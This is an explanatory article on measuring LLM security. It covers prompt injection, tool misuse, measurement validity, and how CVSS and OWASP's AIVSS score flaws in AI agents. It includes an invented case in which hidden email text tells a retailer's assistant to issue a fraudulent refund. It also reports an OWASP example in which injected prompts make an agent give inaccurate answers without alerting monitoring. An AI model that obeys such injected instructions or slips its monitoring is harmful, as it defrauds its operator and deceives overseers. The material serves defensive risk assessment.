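# Quantitative security assurance for large language models: what the frameworks measure and how they are validated

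## Security assurance for language models and what makes a measurement valid

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build these models into customer service desks, coding tools and office software, where a model reads other people's documents and acts on what it reads. Security assurance is justified confidence that such a system meets stated security claims. It differs from security itself because an untested assistant may be secure, but its owner would have no grounds for thinking so. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes a similar distinction at Google, where some teams design and run the protective controls, while assurance work checks that the controls work and continue to work.

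Several groups now publish methods for quantifying that confidence. Judging their numbers requires some knowledge of how attackers work and some measurement theory, most of which comes from psychology.

### How attackers reach a deployed model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) make this distinction in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, and add that the two overlap because an attacker may use an injected instruction to cause a jailbreak, but also to steal data or misuse a tool. Injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives inside a document, email or web page that the model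 reads. An attacker using indirect injection doesn't need an account with the victim, only a way to get text into the model's input.

Language models are structurally vulnerable because they receive the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of natural language, whereas conventional secure software keeps code and data apart. Labels or delimiters around the email help, but they don't guarantee that the model will treat it only as data.

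Data leakage has several sources that need different fixes. A model can reproduce rare passages memorised in training, a retrieval system can fetch documents that the user has no right to see, and logs or hidden instructions can contain passwords. Reducing memorisation, for example, does not prevent the retrieval system from fetching restricted documents.

Tool misuse becomes possible once a model can call programs that send email, query a database or move money. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang regard the "confused deputy" as the most dangerous pattern of tool misuse. In this pattern, a user delegates authority to an agent, which reads an attacker's text and then uses that authority for the attacker's purpose. OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third in its 2026 list of top risks,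 according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP. Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires.

### The deployment as the thing to assess

An invented retailer has a customer-service assistant that reads customer emails, looks up orders and can issue refunds. An attacker buys a coat, receives it, and writes in to ask about delivery times. Below the question, the attacker adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, claiming that the order qualifies for a full refund and telling the assistant to issue it now. An employee who opened the email would not see this paragraph, but the model receives it with the rest of the email. If the model calls the refund tool, the retailer loses the price of the coat. A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. Here, the attacker is anyone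 with an email address, can reach only the inbox, and wants money.

A test of the bare model would reveal little about how much this matters. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore describe a deployment as a tuple, an ordered list of six parts:

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

M is the model. C is the machinery that assembles instructions and other text into the model's input, here the retailer's instructions and the customer's email. D is the set of data sources, such as the order database, and T is the set of tools, here order lookup and refunds. A is the authority the retailer delegates, such as permission to issue small refunds without approval. H covers human oversight and incident response.

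If T no longer includes the refund tool, the hidden paragraph can at worst produce a misleading reply. If the tool stays but a separate program releases a refund only when the warehouse has logged the coat's return, this attack fails whatever the model writes. M is the same in every version. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the same reasoning to rank typical scenarios, giving medium priority to a public chatbot without tools and high priority to an agent with access to email, calendar and browser.

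### Vulnerability, severity, likelihood and risk

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. The retailer's assistant has one because it acts on instructions inside emails. Severity is how much harm would follow if someone exploited the vulnerability. Likelihood is how probable exploitation is over a given period, and risk combines likelihood with harm. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also count exposure, which is how many users, documents and channels can reach the system. The refund flaw could be severe and still carry almost no risk in an assistant that reads mail only from the retailer's own warehouse. Assurance concerns the quality of the evidence behind a belief about any of these.

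For setting priorities among deployments, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose a score:

R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

E stands for exposure, F for how feasible the attack is, I for impact, D for the maturity of the defences and O for observability, which is how well the organisation could reconstruct an incident afterwards. (This D is not the D for data sources in the tuple.) They leave f unspecified, so the formula is a useful checklist but does not yet define a measurement. Which of two systems ranks as the higher risk can depend on how the ratings are combined. Suppose a reviewer rates exposure and impact from 1 to 5 and holds the rest equal. A public chatbot gets 5 for exposure and 1 for impact, and an internal payments agent gets 2 and 3. Adding the ratings makes the chatbot the higher risk, 6 to 5, but multiplying them makes the payments agent the higher risk, also 6 to 5.

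### What arithmetic a number allows

Those 1-to-5 ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distances between them. Severity bands are the usual security example. Critical is worse than High, and High is worse than Medium, but the two gaps need not be equal. An interval scale has equal gaps and an arbitrary zero, as with the dates in a security log. A patch can arrive ten days after a bug report, but no date is twice another. A ratio scale, such as dollars lost to unauthorised refunds, has equal gaps and a true zero. Zero means no loss, and a $2,000 loss is twice a $1,000 loss.

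Averaging requires equal gaps between units, so it makes sense for dates and dollars but not for severity bands. If testers find a Low and a Critical flaw in assistant A, and a Medium and a High flaw in assistant B, which assistant looks worse depends on how the bands are coded. Coding the four bands as 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives both assistants an average of 2.5. Coding them as 1, 2, 3 and 10, on the view that a Critical flaw is far worse than the rest, makes A look worse, 5.5 to 2.5. Coding them as 1, 5, 6 and 7 makes B look worse, 5.5 to 4. All three codings respect the order of the bands, which is the only information the bands contain. Reporting the number of flaws in each band, or the worst band found, avoids this problem. The same doubt applies to CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws, and to AIVSS, OWASP's adaptation of it for AI agents, because using decimals does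 not make the gaps between scores equal.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

A measurement can use a sound scale and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem early because they wanted to test for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They call such a trait a construct, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits Cronbach and Meehl with formalising construct validity in modern psychometrics. Security is also a construct, since it cannot be observed directly either.

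Reliability is whether repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. Two analysts who score the refund flaw separately should arrive at the same number. Reliability is necessary, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that it is not enough, because a test can return the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is meant to measure.

A measurement has construct validity if it captures the property it is named after. If the retailer counted how often the assistant refuses rude requests and reported the result as refund security, the measurement would lack construct validity. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which undesirable output is defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Two judges applying that definition would agree every time,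 but their agreement would have nothing to do with safety. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks (standardised tests), treats construct validity as the overarching question and the narrower kinds of validity as sources of evidence about it.

A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of the property it is meant to measure. A suite of attacks typed into a chat window has poor content validity for an assistant that attackers reach by email. A test can also include items that fall outside the property. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 "harmful" prompts that other researchers had used to measure attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed under a stated procedure. One category covered political activities prohibited by OpenAI's usage policy, and the other researchers had reported success rates above 80% for it on GPT-3.5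 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one of the category's ten prompts would clearly violate the policy, while seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly permissible. Some of the reported successes may therefore have been answers to permissible prompts.

Convergent validity is whether a measurement agrees with other measurements of the same property. For example, two independently written prompt injection tests should rank ten assistants in roughly the same order. Discriminant validity requires weaker agreement with measurements of other properties. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, agreed more closely with rankings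 on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that two tests may agree only weakly because they interpret a vague concept in different but equally defensible ways. Even then, a buyer who has seen only one test's result can infer little about the other. The study also excluded multi-turn tasks, so it provides no direct evidence about agents that read mail and then call tools.

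Predictive validity is whether a measurement forecasts later outcomes. If a security score has it, assistants with worse scores should later lose more money to fraudulent refunds. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which is about evaluating AI agents, frames the question as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. This is the kind of validity that matters most to a retailer deciding whether to switch on the refund tool. It also takes a lot of work to establish, because somebody has to record incidents across many deployments and match them to earlier scores.

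Benchmark developers often skip validation entirely. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, *Measuring what Matters* screened 46,114 articles and examined 445 on benchmarks in detail. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that slightly less than half of the benchmarks came with neither a rationale nor empirical evidence for their construct validity.

### Whether testing can show that a system is secure

Some sceptics think that care over validity will not be enough, because nobody can observe security. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, since the bad outcome could still happen at any later time.

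One malicious email that gets through an email filter refutes the claim that the filter is *sufficient* to prevent unauthorised refunds. Refuting the claim that the filter is *necessary*, so that any assistant without it is insecure, would require an assistant that has no filter and is secure, and nobody can observe that an assistant is secure. New evidence can therefore justify adding a safeguard but never removing one, so safeguards accumulate and defenders have no data for ranking them.

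Herley also rejects the obvious ways around this problem. A designer can replace "security" with a list of goals and check that the system meets them, but an attacker may do something the designer did not foresee. Mathematical proofs depend on assumptions about what attackers can do. Claiming only that the filter improves security does not help either. If attacks do equal harm to assistants with and without the filter, its advocates can reply that the main defence has not failed yet, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare alike until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, detecting any difference would probably take millions of users and several years.

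Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveys work between 1981 and 2008 on representing security with numbers. Verendel found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear" because of a lack of comparison with data from systems in operation. Many of the assumptions came from other fields and had little empirical support in security. "Weak" here means unvalidated, and the survey did not show that quantification must fail.

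Adam Shostack (2010), in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, replied that "security" is too broad a target. No single figure represents health correctly either, but many aspects of health are worth measuring. He suggested a narrower hypothesis, roughly that quantification can make information confidentiality less bad, and argued that operations can improve without a correct measure of security as a whole.

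In *Practicing a Science of Security*, a reply to Herley and van Oorschot's survey *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) argue that falsification is an outdated and overly narrow test of evidence. Meteorologists cannot stage controlled hurricanes but still do science through structured observation, and security researchers can use case studies and natural experiments in the same way. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) retains more of the emphasis on falsification but applies it constructively, arguing that researchers should expect counterexamples to their security claims and revise the claims in response.

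These replies refute the idea that measurement is pointless. They are weaker against Herley's logical point, but Herley supplies a partial remedy. A claim can be refuted once it states when a safeguard should make a difference and what outcome would show that difference. "The assistant is secure against prompt injection" does not meet this standard, but "Of the next 100,000 customer emails, fewer than ten will trigger an unauthorised refund" does, provided the retailer can recognise such refunds. Even if true, the second claim would not establish that the assistant is secure, though it could well change a sensible decision about how much refund authority to give it. It could also mislead people. Verendel's *Some Problems in Quantified Security* cites experiments in which people did not always handle quantitative information rationally, and warns that quantified risk may create decision problems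 of its own.

The numbers on offer for language model deployments differ in what they count, and so in the evidence that would justify relying on them.

| Kind of number | What it counts | Unit | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score | How bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it | Points from 0 to 10, or a band | Independent scorers agree; higher scores go with more exploitation or harm |
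| Attack success rate | Attack attempts, or attack goals, that succeed in a test | Percentage of attempts or goals | Test attacks fit the threat model and adapt to the defence; the judge of success is accurate |
| Confidence bound | The highest failure rate still compatible with a sample, at a stated confidence level | Failures per attempt or per email | Enough trials; a sample that resembles real use and real attacks |
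| Expected financial loss | Average cost of incidents over a period | Dollars per year | Data on how often incidents happen and what they cost |
| Combined grade | Several measurements merged by a rule | Letter or level | A defensible rule for merging; valid inputs; grades that track outcomes |
| Certification result | Whether a product, process or organisation met a written standard | Pass or fail, or a level | Competent, independent assessors; fewer or milder failures among certificate holders |

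## Severity scores and how they are calculated

AIVSS scores flaws in AI agents, which are models that can act through tools, like the retailer's assistant. It starts from the flaw's CVSS score and adjusts it for the agent's capabilities. The two scores use the same severity bands, but a 7 on AIVSS is not equivalent to a 7 on CVSS.

### How CVSS v4.0 scores a flaw

The current rules are in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), from FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams. An analyst rates a flaw on eleven base metrics. These describe the flaw itself, assume a reasonable worst case, and don't depend on who owns the system.

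Five of the metrics describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. Attack Vector records whether the attacker can work across a network or has to be closer. Attack Complexity records whether the attacker must get around a security mechanism. Attack Requirements records whether success depends on some other condition, such as winning a race between two processes. Privileges Required records what access the attacker needs beforehand, and User Interaction records whether a person other than the attacker has to take part.

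The remaining six metrics describe harm to confidentiality (roughly, outsiders can read data), integrity (they can change it) and availability (they can stop the system working). The analyst rates each harm as None, Low or High, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for subsequent systems, meaning anything outside it that is harmed. If a hidden paragraph makes the retailer's assistant issue a refund, the assistant is the vulnerable system and the payment system that sends the money is a subsequent one.

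CVSS version 4.0 converts the ratings into a number with a lookup table. It sorts the metrics into six groups called equivalence sets. *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lays these out as tables. The first set, for example, combines Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction. A flaw reaches its top level only if an attacker can exploit it over a network, without privileges and without anyone else's involvement. A flaw's levels in all six sets together form its MacroVector. OWASP explains in an early version of AIVSS that experts scored the severity of each MacroVector, and that the calculator subtracts a little when a flaw is milder than the worst case in its MacroVector. A CVSS score is therefore a structured expert opinion rather than a count or measurement like a dollar loss.

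CVSS scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists these bands on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page, which also warns that CVSS is not a measure of risk. The NVD supplies only base scores. An organisation can refine these with threat metrics, which reflect whether attackers already have a working exploit, and environmental metrics, which reflect its own safeguards and how much it depends on the system.

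CERT/CC argues that people often misread decimal scores and set poor priorities as a result. Its tables assign a severity band from the equivalence sets without calculating a number. AIVSS cannot do the same because its calculation starts with the decimal score.

### How AIVSS adjusts the score for an agent

Ken Huang, who leads the AIVSS project, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Version 0.8 appears to be the latest as of December 2026.

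OWASP uses SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into an input field, to explain why the adjustment is needed. A flaw that might score 8.0 in a passive reporting tool is worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. AIVSS rates the agent on ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, to capture this difference.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
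|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within a tightly limited list | Broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language used for answering questions | Natural language directly drives tools and planning |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
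| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | No way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles dynamically |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
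| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own instructions or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes |

The sum of the ten ratings determines how much of the distance between the CVSS score and 10 the formula adds back:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The analyst rounds the result to one decimal place. With a factor sum of 10, a threat multiplier of 1 and no mitigation, the uplift equals the gap, so every flaw scores 10.

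The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default, arguing that a demonstration of an attack on an agent is almost as dangerous as the attack itself, because many such exploits are plain sentences that need no compiling and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. This is a reasonable argument for a value near 1, but OWASP offers no calculation to support 0.97 specifically, or 0.50 for flaws with no known exploit.

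The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. To count as strong, safeguards must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable. The default is 1.00 because OWASP considers safeguards for agents to be often incomplete, easy to bypass or untested. The factor goes no lower than 0.67 because OWASP judges that no safeguard can anticipate everything an agent might do. OWASP chose this minimum by consensus, calls it provisional and intends to calibrate it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

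### A minor flaw that becomes High

OWASP publishes ten worked examples, all with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. In the example with the largest uplift, an attacker uses a series of prompt injections to shift the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring system. The example's CVSS score is 2.1. OWASP gives the assistant 1 each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for the other three factors, for a sum of 6.5.

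Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw's rating has risen from Low to High, and most of the final score comes from the agent. The score also depends heavily on the threat multiplier. If nobody had yet demonstrated the attack, the multiplier would be 0.50 and the score would be 4.7, in the Medium band.

Two of the ratings behind this result are doubtful. One is the full mark OWASP gives for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal during the attack. Under the rubric, that mark is for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or run code they generate, although the general question for this factor also mentions changing goals. On the stricter reading, the assistant gets half a mark, which lowers the sum to 6.0 and the score to 6.7, a Medium rating.

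A more basic problem is that OWASP rates User Interaction in CVSS as Active because the attacker must converse with the assistant. FIRST's definition excludes the attacker's own actions, and nobody else has to act in this scenario, so the rating should be None. That change raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6. OWASP presents the agent, not the underlying flaw, as the main source of risk in this case, but under FIRST's rules the flaw alone is already Medium, close to High.

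### Scoring the refund flaw

For the retailer's assistant, the CVSS rating rests on these assumptions:

- The attack arrives over the internet, so Attack Vector is Network.
- The hidden paragraph works reliably and no filter stands in its way, so Attack Complexity is Low and Attack Requirements is None.
- Anyone can buy a coat and send an email, so Privileges Required is None.
- The assistant handles the inbox without staff, so User Interaction is None.
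- The attacker creates a false refund, but only up to the small amount that the assistant may approve, so integrity impact is Low on both the assistant and the payment system.
- Nobody reads secret data and nothing stops working, so the other impacts are None.

In CVSS shorthand, this is AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:L/SA:N. The calculator gives 6.9, at the top of the Medium band.

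The agent ratings need assumptions too. The assistant issues refunds in live operation without approval (autonomy 1) and acts directly on instructions in emails (language 1). Its guardrails must be weak, because otherwise the hidden paragraph would not work (non-determinism 1). It has only two tools, order lookup and refunds (tools 0.5), and bases its decisions on the email and the order record (context 0.5). This example assumes that its logs record which tool it called but not why (opacity 0.5). It starts each email afresh, uses one fixed account, works alone and cannot change itself, so the other four factors score 0 and the sum is 4.5.

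Uplift = (10 − 6.9) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 1.35

AIVSS = (6.9 + 1.35) × 1.00 = 8.25, which rounds to 8.3

The refund flaw is rated High. Another analyst might score the privileges required as Low, because the attacker needs a genuine order before asking for a refund. The CVSS score would then drop to 5.3, but the AIVSS score would drop only to 7.4, which is still High.

The cap on refunds matters more. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) studies a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. It scores a similar attack, in which poisoned text steers a shopping agent before anyone signs the payment. The paper rates the integrity impact as High on both the agent and the payment system, and gets a CVSS score of 8.3 even though it assumes that a user is passively involved. Using 8.3 in the retailer's calculation gives 9.0, which is Critical. This result makes sense because an assistant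 that can pay out large sums is more dangerous than one that can't.

The formula handles a working safeguard less well. Suppose the retailer adds the separate program described earlier, which releases a refund only after the warehouse has logged the coat's return. This attack then fails whatever the model writes. Rating the program as strong mitigation gives 8.25 × 0.67, or 5.5, which is still Medium. An analyst could instead argue that the attack no longer has any impact and set the CVSS score to 0. The formula would still produce 4.4, because the uplift depends on the agent's capabilities even when there is no harm to amplify. In practice an analyst would probably stop scoring at that point, but the formula doesn't require it.

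### Why the scores crowd together

The ten published examples score from 2.1 to 9.4 on CVSS and from 7.1 to 10.0 on AIVSS. Three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low under CVSS, while seven are Critical and three High under AIVSS.

Rearranging the formula explains the crowding. Let u stand for the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier. Before mitigation,

AIVSS = 10u + (1 − u) × CVSS

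The term 10u depends on the agent and on whether an exploit exists, and it sets a minimum score for every flaw in that agent with the same exploit status. The flaw's CVSS score is multiplied by 1 − u, so it affects the result less when the agent is more capable. The table shows this for three flaws, with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Factor sum | CVSS 2.1 | CVSS 5.8 | CVSS 9.4 | Gap between mildest and worst |
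|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| 6.5 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker takes over an agent with code-generation tools and infects internal systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4 and a factor sum of 9. With the same factor sum, a flaw with a CVSS score of only 2.1 would have an AIVSS score of 9.0, which is still Critical. Every flaw is at least High when the factor sum is 7.5 or more, as it is in seven of the ten examples, and every flaw is Critical when the sum reaches 9.5. An organisation with a highly capable agent would therefore find it hard to use these scores to decide which flaws to fix first, which is the usual purpose of a severity score.

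Some of the crowding comes from the choice of examples, which OWASP picked to illustrate the main dangers of agents. Their factor sums range from 6.5 to 9.5. Scores for simpler systems are more spread out, as the upper rows of the table show.

OWASP's method also counts some capabilities twice. OWASP tells analysts to rate the impact on subsequent systems by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then raise the score again for the same reach. The increase over the CVSS score is therefore hard to interpret as danger that CVSS missed.

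### What mitigation does to the score

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part. Unmitigated scores cannot exceed 10, so the maximum is 8.3 (High) if the analyst judges mitigation to be partial and 6.7 (Medium) if the analyst judges it to be strong. For agents with high factor sums, this judgement can change the score by more than the difference between a trivial flaw and a devastating one.

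The cap also conflicts with OWASP's description of CVSS as a "baseline risk floor" to which AIVSS adds. With strong mitigation, the AIVSS score for the tool misuse example falls from 9.9 to 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4. A reduction may be right, since good safeguards lower the danger, and FIRST lets organisations account for their own safeguards through CVSS's environmental metrics. But a reader who compares the two scores could conclude that the flaw is less severe because it is in an agent.

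Partial mitigation is the easier category to abuse. OWASP's general rule keeps the factor at 1.00 unless the analyst can demonstrate effective, validated safeguards, but its definition of partial mitigation includes safeguards that nobody has tested against realistic attacks. A retailer could therefore install an untested email filter, reduce a score from 10.0 to 8.3, and avoid any internal rule that applies only to Critical flaws.

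### OWASP's replies

OWASP anticipates the complaint that agent factors outweigh the technical flaw in the score. It argues that when these factors add a lot to a small CVSS score, the agent is the real source of risk, and the organisation should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. This is good advice for prompt injection, because the retailer can restrict the refund tool but has no patch that reliably fixes the model.

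The advice fits other flaws poorly. In OWASP's supply-chain example, an attacker plants malicious code in a software library that the agent loads at startup. Replacing the library removes the malicious code, however autonomous the agent is. OWASP also writes that patching without constraining the agent "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". When the factor sum is high, this follows from the formula for any patch that makes a flaw milder, so it isn't evidence that capable agents are the main cause of harm. Showing that would require incident data in which comparable flaws cause more damage in agents with higher factor sums.

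OWASP states that AIVSS scores are ordinal, warns against averaging them, and tells readers to treat two scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. This guidance is sound and goes further than many scoring systems do, but following it removes most of the remaining detail from the scores. By band alone, seven of the ten examples are Critical and three are High, whereas CVSS sorts the same examples into four bands.

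The warning also doesn't cover the formula's arithmetic. Adding the ten ratings gives a half-mark for memory the same weight as a half-mark for autonomy, and multiplying the sum by the difference between the CVSS score and 10 treats CVSS points as equal steps. If the inputs are only ordinal, a different numerical coding could be equally defensible and put the same flaw in a different severity band. OWASP still treats a difference that crosses a band boundary, such as 6.8 versus 7.2, as meaningful.

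The band names can also be misleading. OWASP took the AIVSS thresholds from CVSS for consistency, but cautions that the two systems' scores are not directly comparable. Three of the ten examples are Critical under CVSS and seven are under AIVSS, so a company that promises to fix every Critical flaw within a week would need to set new deadlines for AIVSS before using the two together. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method, based on the SSVC approach that CERT/CC uses, to turn the bands into specific actions.

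### How version 0.5 differs

The previous published version, 0.5, used a different formula. OWASP added the ten factor ratings to get a score out of 10 for the agent, then averaged it with CVSS:

AIVSS v0.5 = ((CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier

The average gave the flaw and the agent equal weight, and it could lower a severe flaw's score. In version 0.8, only mitigation can do that. The table compares the published results for the ten examples.

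| Example | CVSS in v0.8 | Factor sum in v0.8 | v0.8 score | v0.5 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical | 8.7 High |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical | 7.6 High |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical | 7.1 High |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical | 7.2 High |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical | 6.3 Medium |
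| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 High | 5.7 Medium |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical | 5.8 Medium |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical | 5.0 Medium |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 High | 4.8 Medium |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 High | 3.0 Low |

Every score rose, and the number of Critical examples went from none to seven. The CVSS scores are the same in both versions except the score for orchestration exploitation, which was 8.3 in version 0.5.

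The new formula accounts for only part of the increase, because OWASP also changed the factors. It dropped goal-driven planning, added reliance on natural language, and reworded others. The factor sum for goal manipulation rose from 4.0 in version 0.5 to 6.5 now. The old formula gives a score of 4.2 with the current inputs, and the current formula gives 5.2 with the old inputs, so neither change alone would have raised the example from Low to High.

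OWASP's severity rating for the supply-chain example, a compromised library, rose from Medium to Critical between versions 0.5 and 0.8 of the framework, although its CVSS score stayed the same. Version 0.5 gave the attack a factor sum of only 1.0, on the grounds that it exploits an ordinary software weakness and the agent's abilities hardly amplify it. Version 0.8 gives it 6.5, with full marks for autonomy, tools, non-determinism, opacity, identity and multi-agent interaction. There are reasonable arguments for both scores.

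Version 0.5 also contains arithmetic errors. In seven of its ten examples, the listed factor ratings add up to less than the published sum. The ratings for tool misuse total 7.0, for instance, but OWASP reported 8.5. Correcting the sums lowers the severity score for cascading failures from 7.1 to 6.8 and for orchestration exploitation from 7.2 to 6.9, which moves both from High to Medium. The factor sums in version 0.8 are all correct.

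Both versions remain in use. Aviv and colleagues used the version 0.5 average months after version 0.8 came out, adding a mitigation factor that they set to 1. They catalogued 48 threats to the payments protocol and found that eight reached the High band in at least one type of deployment. One of the eight was the poisoned-text attack, with a CVSS score of 8.3, a factor sum of 6.5 and a final score of 7.2. The version 0.8 formula would give 9.4 for the same inputs. They rated another threat, the reuse of a signed payment authorisation, as Medium at 6.3 for a single agent, although its CVSS score was 8.9. Version 0.8 would make it Critical at 9.3. AIVSS scores can therefore be compared only if each is reported with its version number, CVSS ratings and ten factor ratings.

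## Whether severity scores are reliable and predictive

Anyone who has an AIVSS score's version number and ratings can recalculate it, but the score may still be a poor measure of danger. A second analyst might rate the same flaw differently. The method might give trivial and serious attacks nearly the same score, or attackers might ignore the flaws that score highest. Most of the evidence on these problems concerns ordinary software, but it is relevant to AIVSS because AIVSS builds on CVSS.

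### Agreement on AIVSS bands

In their August 2026 analysis of Google's payments protocol, Aviv and colleagues tested whether different people would give the same threats similar severity scores. One person had originally scored all 48 threats. Eight others, from universities and industry, then independently rated 15 threats each, including five that all eight rated. This gave 120 sets of ratings covering 25 threats. The raters filled in the eleven CVSS metrics and the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the scores and severity bands, so raters' arithmetic errors could not cause disagreement. In 111 of the 120 sets (92.5%), the band matched the original.

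Raters can reach a figure like this fairly easily when most items belong in one band. Only eight of the 48 threats reached High in any type of deployment, so at least 17 of the 25 were Medium or lower. If most of those were Medium, a rater who scored nearly everything as Medium would often match the original band without judging individual threats well. Statisticians correct for this by subtracting the agreement they would expect from chance:

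Agreement coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Coefficients that correct for chance agreement depend heavily on how they estimate it. Suppose two analysts sort 100 threats into Medium and High. They both choose Medium for 90 threats and High for 2, and they disagree on the other 8, with each analyst choosing High for four. They agree 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a common coefficient, estimates chance agreement from how often the analysts use each band. Each analyst chose Medium 94 times, so chance alone would produce about 89% agreement, and alpha is only 0.29. Gwet's coefficient uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement when one band dominates, about 11% here, and is 0.91. Alpha is more informative if the purpose is to find the High threats, because at least one analyst chose High for ten threats and they agreed on only two of them.

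Aviv and colleagues' main measure of agreement was AC2, a weighted form of Gwet's coefficient, which was 0.984 (95% confidence interval 0.963 to 1.000). Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was 0.802 (0.520 to 0.978). They had hypothesised that the lower end of the AC2 interval would be at least 0.61, a conventional threshold for substantial agreement. The AC2 interval met this threshold, but the lower end of the alpha interval fell below it. Both coefficients used quadratic weighting, so on a four-band scale, two raters who are one band apart earn eight-ninths of the credit for full agreement, even if the difference is between Medium and High.

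The raters probably agreed well, but 25 threats are too few to show how well. Their working conditions also made agreement easier. The researchers told them which deployment to assume, gave them written rules for awarding the most contentious factors, and had them practise on two examples. A company's analysts usually have to work out the attack and the deployment for themselves.

The study used version 0.5 of AIVSS, so its results don't carry over directly to version 0.8. The poisoned-text attack on a shopping agent scored 7.2 under version 0.5. A rater who gave it half a mark less on one factor would get 6.9, which moves it from High to Medium. Under version 0.8, the same half-mark reduction lowers the score from 9.4 to 9.3, and the attack stays Critical. Scores for mild flaws in capable agents are less stable. A half-mark reduction lowers OWASP's goal manipulation example from 7.1 to 6.7.

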